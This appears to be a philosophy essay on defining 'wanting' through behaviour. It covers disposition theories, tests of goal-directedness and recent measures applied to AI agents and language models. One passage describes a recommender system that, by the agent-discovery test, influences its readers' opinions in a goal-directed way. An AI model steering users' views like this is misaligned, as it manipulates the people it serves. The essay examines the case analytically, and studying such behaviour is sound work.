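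Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* distinguishes freedom of action, which is roughly the absence of physical restraint, from freedom of the will, which is the freedom to want what one wants to want. The woman in the locked room lacks freedom of action, which she would gain if someone opened the door. The unwilling addict lacks freedom of the will, and removing physical restraints can't provide it.

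The definition's defender has a good reply here. Suppose we offer both men a pill that permanently removes the craving. The unwilling addict would swallow it, and the wanton would have no particular reason to. So the difference between them does show up at the boundary, provided we use a set of baselines, as we did for the two sugars, and include one in which the pill is available. We can then truthfully say that the addict wants the drug and also wants to be rid of the craving.

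Offering an addict a pill that would cure his craving doesn't always show whether he wants to be cured. The craving may be so strong that it keeps him from taking the pill, because he knows that the pill would end his pleasure in the drug. We would have to see what he does without the craving, but by then he is already cured. Removing an obstacle to a want can also remove the want. And even if he takes the pill, that shows only that he would remove the craving if he could, not that the craving is an interference. He might equally remove a conscience that kept him from cheating his brother.

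People often call addiction a compulsion because of a general assumption about choice, that nobody willingly chooses what is bad for him (Heyman 2017). Addicts go back to drugs that are bad for them, so people conclude that they cannot really be choosing. Heyman finds the same reasoning more than four hundred years ago, among British clergy who called drunkenness a disease that robbed people of reason. This is an everyday example of the circularity argument, since people count the craving as interference because they have already decided that the addict cannot want the drug.

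Frankfurt's own criterion is better, because it relies on what the addict wants, not on what is good for him. In *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, Sripada (2017) describes the unwilling addict and one who is happy to be addicted. Neither controls what he does, but they differ in whether taking the drug expresses who he is. If we use this difference to decide what counts as interference, the craving interferes with the unwilling addict but not with the willing one.

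But the criterion uses a want, the second-order volition, to define the absence of interference, which was itself supposed to define wants. Frankfurt could escape the circle by treating second-order volitions as basic, but then the definition would not cover interference inside bacteria. It would not cover interference inside dogs either, since MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* reports that he counted non-human animals and children as wantons.

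The second-order volition also probably should not always decide what counts as interference. Suppose a young man from a strict family loves to dance but has learned to be ashamed of it, and would take a pill to get rid of the desire. By Frankfurt's test, his love of dancing is the force that is not his own. His friends might well think that the shame is what interferes, and his behaviour will not show which view is right, whether or not he goes into the dance hall.

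## When removing the interference changes the want

Suppose everyone agrees that the lock is the only interference for the woman in the locked room, and that e₀ is the same room with the door open. By this definition, she wants to leave if and only if she would leave in e₀. Philosophers once defined dispositions in general this way, but most have given it up because setting up the test can change the disposition we are testing.

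The old definition is called the simple conditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it like this:

An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if it were the case that C.

A glass is disposed to break when struck if striking it would make it break. For wants, the condition C is the absence of interference, and the response M is whatever the system would then put out or take in.

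### Finks

C. B. Martin thought of the best-known counterexample in 1957, but did not publish it until 1994. Call a wire "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a machine, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and immediately makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if something touched it, so the analysis implies that it is live, but it is dead. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it, so the analysis implies that the wire is dead although it is live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports George Molnar's point that fuses are real examples of reverse-cycle finks.

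Removing the interference can change what an agent wants. Tom is stuck in a meeting room with a jammed lock, and he hammers on the door because he wants to get out. But his wish to leave a room always vanishes when he hears a key turn, so if someone unlocked the door, he would sit down and finish his coffee. Defining his want by his unimpeded behaviour therefore implies that he wants to stay, even while he is hammering on the door.

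Clara is in the room opposite, also locked in, and absorbed in a novel. She doesn't want to go anywhere. If her door opened, she would smell baking from the café downstairs, want a bun, and go out to buy one. The definition implies that she wants to leave now, even though she hasn't thought of leaving.

Someone might object that Tom's case depends on impossible timing. If his wish lasts for a moment after the key turns, he should leave in that moment, and if it doesn't last at all, the sound of the key must end it instantly. Lewis answered the same objection about the wire in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). A circuit-breaker can prevent an electrocution without acting instantly, because a fatal shock takes time and the breaker only has to cut it short. Tom also needs time to leave, and his wish can disappear while he puts on his coat.

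Lars Gundersen and Sungho Choi defend the simple analysis by denying that Martin described his cases correctly. On their view, the wire attached to the electro-fink really is live. Lewis argued against this kind of defence with the example of a sorcerer who is fond of a particular glass and resolved to cast a spell that toughens it as soon as anything strikes it, so it would not break. But he has not done anything yet, and the glass is exactly like the others from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis concluded that a thing's dispositions depend on its intrinsic properties and the laws of nature.

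This seems right about wants too, at least in Clara's case. A double of Clara could be in the same frame of mind and reading the same page, but in a building without a café. It would be odd to say that Clara wants to leave and her double does not, when the only difference is that someone is baking two floors below Clara.

Tom's case is less clear, because part of his own psychology removes his wish. If Choi is right about internal interference, Tom never had a disposition to leave. In *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), Lauren Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts finks should accept internal ones. Tom's hammering seems to support her, although he may have hammered only because he wanted the door unlocked.

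### Masks, antidotes and mimics

A lock stops the woman from acting on her wish to leave but leaves the wish intact. Mark Johnston (1992) called this kind of interference a mask, like packing that keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Alexander Bird (1998) added antidotes, which stop a process that has already begun. As *Teleological Dispositions* observes, a poison may be killing you even though you could still survive by taking the antidote.

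The unimpeded-behaviour definition uses e₀ to remove masks, but a single e₀ has to remove the masks on all of a system's wants at once. Suppose the woman in the locked room wants to finish her accounts before she goes. She can work with the door shut, but when it is open, the noise from the corridor stops her from adding up the figures, so she gives up and leaves. Finishing her accounts is then missing from W(s), because opening the door unmasked one want and masked another. We could remove the noise as well, but our reason for calling it interference would be that she wants to do her accounts, which would make the definition circular again.

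Antidotes are a problem because they can look just like finks. Every evening a man starts to ring his former wife, and his sister stops him before the call connects. She acts as an antidote if she takes the phone out of his hand, since he still wants to ring, and as a fink if she changes his mind, since he then no longer wants to. His behaviour may be the same either way, because he dials most of the number and doesn't finish.

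A mimic makes an object respond as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Johnston imagined a sturdy gold chalice and an angel who dislikes it so much that he would make it shatter if anyone dropped it. Lewis used a similar story, which he credited to Daniel Nolan. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone called the Hater of Styrofoam tears the dish apart when he hears it. The dish would end up broken if struck, but we would hesitate to call it fragile.

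Suppose a parrot squawks when its cage door creaks. Its owner thinks the squawk is a request to come out, so he lifts the bird out whenever he opens the door. The parrot is happy on its perch, but when the door is open, its squawk causes its owner to take it out. If an output is any change that a system produces in its surroundings, then the owner lifting the parrot out is one of the parrot's outputs, and the definition implies that the parrot wants it.

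Lewis replied that fragile things, such as the dish, break by a fairly direct and standard process, which does not involve a man tearing them up. He added that not every concept works like this. HIV kills through other infections, and we still call it a lethal virus. Wanting seems more like lethality than fragility. A baby who cries until someone brings milk wants the milk, although other people fetch it. So we can't exclude the parrot's case by requiring that a system get what it wants by its own direct efforts. The difference between the baby and the parrot must be in why each makes the noise, which a list of outputs doesn't record.

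### Wanting the lock gone

Martin's wires are instances of the conditional fallacy, which Shope described in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). Roughly, someone commits it by defining a thing in terms of what would happen under some condition, without noticing that the thing may depend on whether the condition holds. Shope found the fallacy in the work of several epistemologists and in John Rawls's definition of "good". A blog post, *dispositions and counterfactual* (2006), gives another example. Suppose I ought to believe whatever an ideal version of me would believe. He would believe that he is ideal, but I shouldn't believe that I am.

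The definition of wanting makes the same mistake about any want whose object is the interference itself. Three people in locked rooms show how:

| | With the door locked | With the door open |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to leave | Hammers on the door | Walks out |
| Wants only not to be locked in | Hammers on the door | Stays and reads |
| Doesn't mind the lock | Reads | Stays and reads |

The definition uses only the right-hand column, so it gives the second and third people the same wants. But one of them desperately wants somebody to come and undo the lock. She wants to stop being a prisoner, and in e₀ she has nothing to escape from.

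Other wants have the same structure. A man draws his curtains because a neighbour keeps looking in. If the neighbour's gaze is the interference, then at e₀ nobody is looking in and he leaves the curtains open, so he does not count as wanting privacy. A walker with a stone in her boot wants relief, but without the stone she has no reason to stop and unlace the boot. The bacterium *E. coli* swims away from certain chemicals, but it cannot do so in a drop that contains none of them.

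These wants are missing from the list because e₀ already satisfies them, as a defender could point out. But the definition counts only what a system puts out and takes in, not everything that is true of its surroundings. If we added every feature of e₀ to the list, even the person who doesn't mind the lock would count as wanting an open door, and as wanting the wallpaper too.

A better reply is that the lock interferes with the wish to leave, whereas the lack of a key interferes with the wish to be rid of the lock. So we should test for that second wish by putting a key on the table in the locked room. The second person would unlock the door and go back to her book, and the third would leave the key where it was.

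This works, and it shows that such wants do appear in behaviour. But the locked room is now impeded for one want and unimpeded for another, so we have to know which want we are looking for before we can choose which situation to observe. The definition can then confirm a want we already suspect, but W(s) was supposed to produce the whole list of wants from one situation.

The table also shows why Tom is hard to classify. He hammers when the door is locked and stays when it opens, exactly like the second person, so perhaps he never wanted to go anywhere and only wanted not to be shut in. We can't settle this just by watching what he does when the door is locked and when it is open. But while it is still locked, we could offer him a choice between leaving at once through a hatch, on condition that he doesn't come back today, and having the lock removed in an hour. He should take the hatch if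 he wants to leave, but he may well wait if he wants only to be free to leave.

### Lewis: keeping the inner basis

Lewis tried to save the conditional by adding to it. He assumed that when a glass is fragile, it has some property B, such as its molecular structure, that would join with a blow to cause it to break. A fink works by taking B away. So we should ask what the glass would do if something struck it *and* it kept B for long enough to finish breaking. Adapted to wants and somewhat simplified, his proposal is:

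x wants to do r if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if nothing interfered and x kept B for long enough, the absence of interference and B would together cause x to do r.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. Lewis required the property to be intrinsic because of cases like Willie's. Willie is a weak pacifist, but his very large brother is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt because of the brother's disposition, not Willie's.

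The proposal gives the right result for Tom if he did want to leave. Let B be his wish to leave. If the door opened and he somehow kept that wish, he would walk out.

The formula W(s) = f(s, e₀) puts the system into e₀ in its present state s, but whether this keeps the want the same depends on how long s lasts. If s is only Tom's starting state, he hears the key, s changes, and he sits down. If s must stay the same throughout, he cannot hear the key, see the open door or move his legs, since all of these would change his internal state. Lewis rejected a similar idea about the glass. If its whole intrinsic character stayed the same, it could not bend or vibrate, so it would survive the blow, contrary to what we know about glass. We therefore have to hold fixed only the part of s that constitutes Tom's wish to leave, but we cannot identify that part from his outputs.

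A clear drawback of the repair is that two systems can behave alike and still have different wants. Imagine a clockwork man who hammers on locked doors and sits down when they open, with nothing inside him that would ever carry him through one. Suppose he behaves as Tom does in every possible circumstance. On Lewis's test, Tom wants to leave and the clockwork man does not. A defender can fairly reply that the definition requires only that there be *some* B, whatever it is made of, so it could still apply to bacteria and firms. But we can no longer check what a system wants by watching what crosses its boundary.

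Clara is more of a problem for Lewis. He required B to be the complete cause of the response, as far as the thing's own properties go. This excludes a glass that has only half of what it needs to break and would acquire the other half when struck. Clara, however, already has the taste for buns and the sense of smell that would send her downstairs. Only the smell comes from outside. Lewis's test therefore seems to imply that she wants to leave. We would like to say that she is only apt to start wanting to leave, but this distinction is between two inner states that would both lead her to the café.

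On Lewis's analysis, a glass can have one property that disposes it to break when struck and another that disposes it to lose the first when struck, so it is disposed both to break and not to break. This looks strange for a glass but quite natural for a person. Tom, for example, may be disposed both to leave and to stay. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, complained that philosophers had failed to recognize that we might have conflicting behavioural dispositions. People's desires often conflict, so a theory of wanting ought to allow for such dispositions.

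The packed glass is still a counterexample, because it keeps its molecular structure when struck and does not break. Lewis replied by adding "without packing" to the description of the disposition. For the man with the telephone, we would add "while his sister is out". Every new mask would need another such clause. The repair also does not help with the case of the woman who only wants the lock gone. If she keeps her wish after the door opens, she has nothing left to do to fulfil it.

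### Fara: what the system does as a rule

Michael Fara concluded that dispositions shouldn't be defined with conditionals. *Dispositions and Their Ascriptions* proposes that something is disposed to M when C if and only if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it Ms when C. "It Ms when C" is a habitual, a sentence about what something generally does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "John walks to school", which remains true if he gets a lift in bad weather. Similarly, a poison kills when swallowed, even though it doesn't kill people who take the antidote in time. Requiring an intrinsic property excludes coincidences, such as it happening to rain whenever someone leaves the house.

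On this account, a dog wants to go into the garden if something about the dog explains why it goes out when the door opens. The dog may stay in during a thunderstorm, or when a visitor has a biscuit, and still count as wanting to go out. This is close to how people talk about what animals want, and it deals with masks better than Lewis's proposal does.

But many wants are not habitual. Perhaps the woman in the locked room likes to stay late but wants to go home at four today because her sister is visiting. On most days, "She goes home when the door is open" is true of her only after six. We could restrict the sentence to her present state and ask what someone in that state does when the door opens. But perhaps nobody has ever been in exactly that state. Then we would have no habit to report, and the sentence would have to mean something like "she would leave, other things being equal".

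Yli-Vakkuri (2010), in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, argues that Fara's analysis is equivalent to a kind of *ceteris paribus* conditional, with no evident advantage over a simpler one that Martin had already considered. If he is right, it faces the same charge of triviality as other *ceteris paribus* claims. Fara's account also needs an inner property to explain the habit, so, like Lewis's, it is not purely behavioural.

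### Manley and Wasserman: counting cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman replaced the single test with many. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), they pointed out several further problems for conditional analyses, including one they called Achilles' heels. A tough block may have a single weak spot, and the next blow may be one that would land there. The block would then break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Their solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is that x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is a scenario in which C holds and every other causally relevant detail is specified.

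Let C be "the door is open", and suppose there are only 20 cases, all weighted equally. They differ in who is in the corridor, what the weather is like, how the door came open, and so on. Let a suitable proportion be more than half.

| | Cases in which she or he leaves | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| The woman who wants to leave | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Clara | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Tom | 1 of 20 | 5% |

The woman stays in three cases, two because a friend in the corridor persuades her to and one because the corridor is full of smoke. These exceptions do not matter, even if one of them is what would actually happen tonight. Clara leaves only in the three cases with a smell of baking. She has a weakness for buns, and the café happens to be baking now. The method therefore gives the right answer about her, which Lewis's method apparently did not.

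Counting cases gives the wrong answer about Tom if he did want to leave, because he gets out in only one case, when the lock gives way silently while he is leaning on the door. An electro-fink is a separate machine, so most cases will not include it, but every case includes Tom's psychology. Counting cases therefore handles interference from outside the agent much better than interference from the agent's own psychology.

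The result also depends on the weights. Suppose the friend is in the corridor most evenings, so we count each of the two cases with her in it ten times. The total weight is then 18 + 20 = 38, and the cases in which the woman leaves have a weight of 17, or about 45% of the total. She no longer counts as wanting to leave, although neither she nor anything she would do has changed. The encyclopedia adds that there are infinitely many real cases, so it is hard even to say what a proportion of them would be. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, found the proposal very interesting but argued that it needs maximally specific conditionals. "The door opens on a rainy evening" would then be far too vague to count as one case.

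Manley and Wasserman's account lets us compare dispositions. A glass is more fragile than a mug if it would break in a greater proportion of cases, whereas a simple conditional statement doesn't allow for degrees. But these proportions don't measure the strength of a want. A timid man who longs to leave a dinner party may go in 30% of cases because he is afraid of offending the host, while a guest who would only slightly prefer to be at home, and doesn't care about the host, may go in 95%.

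The person who only wants not to be locked in undoes the lock in none of the 20 cases, because the door is open in all of them. Barbara Vetter's later theory suggests a way to include her. According to the encyclopedia, Vetter drops the condition C and asks only whether the thing would M in enough of the relevant cases. If these cases include locked rooms with a key on the table, the theory can count the woman's wish, but only if we give such rooms enough weight. Unlike Lewis's and Fara's accounts, this keeps wanting a matter of outward behaviour. But some of that behaviour now takes place in locked rooms, so wants are no longer defined by what a system does when nothing interferes.

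## Goals and the response to obstacles

Lewis, Fara and the others try to work out what a system would do without interference. The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), instead looked for signs of purpose in how a system responds to obstacles.

James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo near Juliet. With nothing in the way, the filings fly straight to the magnet and Romeo walks straight to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card for as long as it is there, though they could get closer to the magnet by going round the edge. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way to Juliet. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path, which may or may not reach the magnet, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path as much as he needs to.

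His second pair was a bubble and a frog, both rising through a pail of water towards the air. If someone turns a jar of water upside down over the pail, the bubble stays trapped beneath the jar's upturned base, while the frog explores until it swims down and out under the rim.

At the baseline, W(s) contains a movement towards something for both the filings and Romeo. Anyone who accepts that the ball wants to roll downhill can also accept that the filings want the magnet. But the definition then leaves out James's observation that Romeo walks in that direction because it gets him to Juliet.

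James made the choice of means to an end his criterion of mind, but such a choice may not be enough to show that something has a mind. He reported that a headless frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot, and that if someone amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some writers of his time inferred that the frog's spinal cord acts for a purpose, and James did not say whether they were right. It seems safer to treat the choice of means as evidence of a goal, and to leave open whether whatever has the goal also has a mind.

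### A ball and a walker

Suppose we release a ball from each of ten evenly spaced points along the top of a slope. We then ask a walker who has a bus to catch to set off from the same points, and count how often the ball and the walker each reach the road at the bottom.

| Layout | Ball arrives | Walker arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Clear slope | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Wall below four of the starting points | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
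| Ditch right across, with one plank over it | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fence right across, with a stile | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All layouts | 17 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

In the one case where the walker does not arrive, it is getting dark and she misses the stile. The unimpeded-behaviour definition uses only the first row, where the ball and the walker behave the same way. Manley and Wasserman also counted cases, but here we deliberately add obstacles and count arrivals at a particular place.

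We can define an obstacle without mentioning wants. Let o₀ be what the system puts out at the baseline e₀, and let g(o, e) be what comes about when it puts out o in circumstances e. Take some outcome G that comes about at e₀, such as reaching the road. Then

e is an obstacle to G if g(o₀, e) does not include G

the system gets round the obstacle if g(o₁, e) includes G, where o₁ is what it puts out in e

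For the walker, o₀ is walking straight down. In the last layout, that would leave her standing against the fence, so the fence is an obstacle to reaching the road. Her actual output, o₁, is a detour to the stile. We can identify the obstacle by knowing about fences and legs, without knowing what she wants, so we avoid the circularity of defining interference as whatever frustrates a want. But we have to choose an outcome before we can test it, so we can no longer get the whole list of wants from one observation.

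The test also rules out some outputs that nobody wants. On soft ground, the walker leaves footprints as reliably as she reaches the road. She still reaches the road despite obstacles, but if the ground freezes, she doesn't stop to stamp on it until it takes a print. We can therefore exclude footprints from her goals without knowing what she believes.

If we identify goals by counting how often something reaches an end state, we still attribute them too readily to some simple objects. A marble reaches the bottom of a bowl from every starting point, even if we nudge it off course.

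### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers of science worked on this problem in the mid-twentieth century. Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), called behaviour plastic when it could reach the same goal in a range of circumstances, and Ernest Nagel added persistence. Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* follows Nagel and defines persistence as a system's tendency to return to a trajectory after being knocked off it, and plasticity as a tendency to find that trajectory from many starting points. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* distinguishes the two slightly differently. A persistent system reaches its goal by holding its course despite disturbances, and a plastic one reaches it by changing course to allow for them.

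Babcock and McShea's main example is a dung beetle, which collects a ball of dung and then hurries away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. The beetle keeps to its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. If an obstacle briefly turns it back towards the pile, it still ends up moving away from the pile.

The marble seems to pass both tests. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the compensating variables to be independent. In a heated house, the laws of physics allow the cold coming through a window and the heat from the boiler to vary separately, and they match only because someone connected a thermostat. But when we push the marble up the side of the bowl, the force returning it is not independent of the push, because the marble's position fixes that force. Nagel's requirement excludes the marble, but it depends on how the system works inside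 as well as how it behaves.

McShea prefers to count simple cases as goal-directed. According to his field theory, a goal-directed thing is a small entity inside a larger field that guides it. *Machine wanting* adds that the entity moves partly independently of the field, so it can stray and return. The beetle's field is the pattern of polarized light in the sky. A rock falling down a well is in a gravitational field, so Babcock and McShea count it as goal-directed too, but only minimally.

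The theory does not classify the rock as an agent. It contrasts a swimmer whom a rip current carries away from the beach with one who swims out to escape some noisy children. On this account, a field directs both swimmers, but the second swimmer's wants are fields inside her brain, so she directs herself. Agency therefore depends on how much of the guidance is internal. The theory explains how anything manages to be persistent and plastic, which an account based on those two properties alone does not. However, it identifies the second swimmer's want with a state of her brain, so it no longer defines wanting in terms of behaviour.

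The beetle also shows that an agent can want something and not persist. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. They presumably wanted to leave as much as before but could not tell which way to walk. So a system that fails to get round an obstacle may lack information or skill rather than the goal.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

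William Powers, who applied control engineering to psychology, turned the response to disturbances into a procedure for identifying a person's goal in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He often demonstrated it with two equal rubber bands knotted together. Ann hooks a finger through one end and secretly decides to keep the knot over a mark on the table. Ben holds the other end and has to find out what she is doing.

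1. Ben guesses at something Ann might be controlling, such as the position of the knot.
2. He works out what a disturbance would do to it if nobody were controlling it. If he moves his end 10 cm to the left and her finger stays still, the knot should move about 5 cm to the left.
3. He moves his end and watches. If the knot moves 5 cm, his guess was wrong and he tries another.
4. If the knot hardly moves, he looks for whatever cancelled the disturbance. Ann's finger has moved 10 cm to the right.
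5. He checks that she has to perceive the knot to do this by hiding it behind a card. The knot should now drift when he pulls. If it stays put, something else is holding it in place.

Ann wants the thing that stays the same, not a particular position for her finger, even though moving her finger is the most conspicuous thing she does. *The Road to Wanting*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how this could mislead an investigator. Someone who studied heated houses without knowing about thermostats would find that cold weather makes houses burn more gas but makes no visible difference to the temperature indoors. He might conclude that gas has nothing to do with warmth.

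The unimpeded-behaviour definition is awkward to apply to a system of this kind. If Ben leaves his end alone and the knot is already over the mark, Ann keeps her finger still. A thermostat in a room at the right temperature switches nothing on. At a baseline without disturbances, W(s) is almost empty for both because whatever each controls is already at its target, so we can find out what they control only by disturbing it.

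### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI wants something "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps turning back towards some target whatever gets in its way. He does not claim that it feels anything. He thinks this kind of wanting is more or less the same as being able to finish long, difficult tasks. The world is too large and surprising to plan for completely in advance, so a system that succeeds has to keep finding new ways to reach its target.

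*The Road to Wanting* applies the idea to simpler things. An object rolling down a mountain would count as having a goal if it kept changing course to avoid ravines where it would get stuck. Animals can get around many kinds of obstacle, and the supplement suggests that natural selection favoured this ability because general strategies for reaching an outcome work against more obstacles than fixed routines do.

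One of its examples is a digger wasp studied by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. The wasp drags a dead cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He reported doing this forty times with the same result. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. If Fabre had left the crickets alone, he would have seen no difference between the colonies.

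The first wasp may also have wanted the cricket in the burrow, since she kept trying for forty rounds. In Fulda's terms she was persistent but not plastic, because she repeated the same course when she needed a different one. Soares's sense of "want" puts more weight on plasticity. According to the supplement, though, the second wasp may have had only slightly less rigid reflexes, since nobody can read the difference from her neurons.

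### Agents that would adapt

Walls and moved crickets obstruct an action. A more radical test is to change the action's effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would have been no bigger if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price.

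The simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. We can calculate the mouse's chance of getting the cheese from these figures, and then change how slippery the floor is or where the cheese is. The last column shows how a ball that always rolls to the right would do.

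| Moves the way it chose | Cheese is on the right | Best choice for the mouse | Mouse gets cheese | Ball reaches cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | Right | 70% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | Left | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | Left | 70% | 30% |

In the third row, the mouse sets off to the left because it will probably slide to the right. Nothing blocks the mouse in any of the three rows, yet it changes what it does and keeps the same chance of getting the cheese. To do this, it has to be able to learn that the ice has changed, for instance over many trials. A mouse that met the new ice only once would look like the ball.

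Kenton and colleagues represent this with two layers of variables. The first contains what happens in a single trial: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The second contains the rules behind them, such as how slippery the ice is and how the mouse chooses. An agent's rule for choosing changes in response to the other rules. We can also use the procedure to distinguish ends from means. We arrange for the mouse to get the cheese wherever it is, and then change the ice again. If the mouse doesn't change how it chooses, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

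The procedure provably identifies the agents and their goals correctly under five assumptions. One is that agents always make the best choice open to them, which real mice do not. The demonstrations are worked examples, not experiments on animals. The most striking concerns a system that recommends articles. It is supposed to have no reason to change anyone's opinions, because its score depends on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original views. But if the designers built that model from data on past users, then a change in how people react to recommended articles would change the predicted clicks, and the system would recommend different things. By this test, the system is influencing its readers in a goal-directed way.

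### A measure of goal-directedness

The test in *Discovering Agents* says whether a system is an agent but not how much of one. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the question into a number. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us to predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

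MEG_U(π) = max over q in Q_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log q(D | Pa_D) − log 1/n_D ) ]

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, the probability of each choice in each situation, and U is a utility function that measures how good each outcome would be. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. For each decision, Pa_D is whatever directly influences it, such as the position of the cheese, and n_D is the number of options. Q_U is a set of models of how something pursuing U would behave, one for each level of success from hopeless to perfect. Each model is as random as it can be while achieving its level on average. The formula finds the model that predicts the system best, and E_π averages the result over what the system does. The score is how much better that model predicts the system than blind guessing would.

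Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse can see which. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the score of a mouse that goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of −0.50, guessing manages −0.69, and the difference is 0.19. The formula gives these scores for other behaviour:

| Behaviour | MEG for getting the cheese |
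|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The fourth row could describe a ball on a tilted board. It gets the cheese half the time, but assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict where it goes. If we had put the cheese on the left every time, the ball and the first mouse would both have scored 0.69, just as Romeo and the filings behave alike when no wall is in the way. The result in the last row may be surprising, but MacDermott and colleagues intend it, because consistently missing the cheese is no more accidental than consistently getting it. They note that anyone who dislikes this result could give such behaviour a negative score.

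The measure was tested on simulated policies in a grid of four rows by ten columns. The policy has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping on a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes pushes it an extra square up. In the first experiment, the score fell towards zero as the policies were made more random. In the second, the policies stayed optimal but the target was enlarged from one square to a stretch of several. The score for reaching the target fell, since doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. A search over many possible utility functions still gave a high score, because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the target and so also fitted a narrower goal.

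The measure has weaknesses as a test of wanting. Someone has to choose which variables to consider, and with enough freedom in the choice of utility function, anything that acts predictably gets the maximum score for producing its own actions. The ball on the tilted board, for example, counts as perfectly goal-directed towards going left. The score also depends on the situations the system actually meets, so if it never meets an obstacle, its score doesn't reflect how it would respond to one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could help here. Kenton and colleagues' earlier method is also better at separating means from ends. The mouse on the icy floor chooses without seeing the cheese, so once we know where it ended up, knowing its choice doesn't help us predict whether it got any. In cases like this, the mouse's MEG for its position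 is at least as high as its MEG for the cheese, although it cares about its position only as a means.

### Recent tests on language models

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a language model in small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to fetch a key to open a locked door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. But objects that looked like goals and did nothing also systematically drew it off course, perhaps because the model had learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in a game. A test with only the locked door would have missed this. Distractions seem to count as obstacles as much as barriers do.

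Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for what Braithwaite called plasticity, reaching the same end by different means, inside a model that writes computer code. They recorded the output of 122 of its attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, just before the model began a step such as checking for palindromes. Then they inserted the recording while the model was working on a program in another language. In up to 96 per cent of cases, the model showed this plasticity by carrying out the original step, written properly in the new language. Another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches.

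The study found that the model persisted only in the sense that it kept a trace of the current step until it had finished writing that step. Models of the size studied did not reliably keep to a goal when something unexpected got in the way. The study also concluded that the model repeatedly reads the task from the instructions, compares it with what it has written so far, and does what remains, rather than carrying its goal forward from word to word.

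*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states, because a score only shows how well some formal model fits the system. This is true of MEG, whose inventors took the idea from Dennett and might accept the point. The score is still not arbitrary, because two people who agree on the variables and the obstacles will get the same count of arrivals, just as two people who agree on e₀ will see the same behaviour there.

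### Thermostats

A common objection is that the response to obstacles is too broad a criterion for wanting something. When someone opens a window in winter, a thermostat runs the heating for longer. The thermostat passes Powers's test and has persistence and plasticity, but few people think it wants the room to be warm.

Kenton and colleagues can exclude the thermostat because it does not adapt. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on as the room got colder, so by their definition it is not an agent. They add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They treat most AI systems trained by reward and punishment in the same way, since the finished system no longer learns. This reply is harder to accept for the bacterium.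 If sugar became poisonous tomorrow, a single *E. coli* cell would presumably still swim towards it, and only its descendants might change, so the definition seems to imply that the lineage wants sugar but the cell doesn't.

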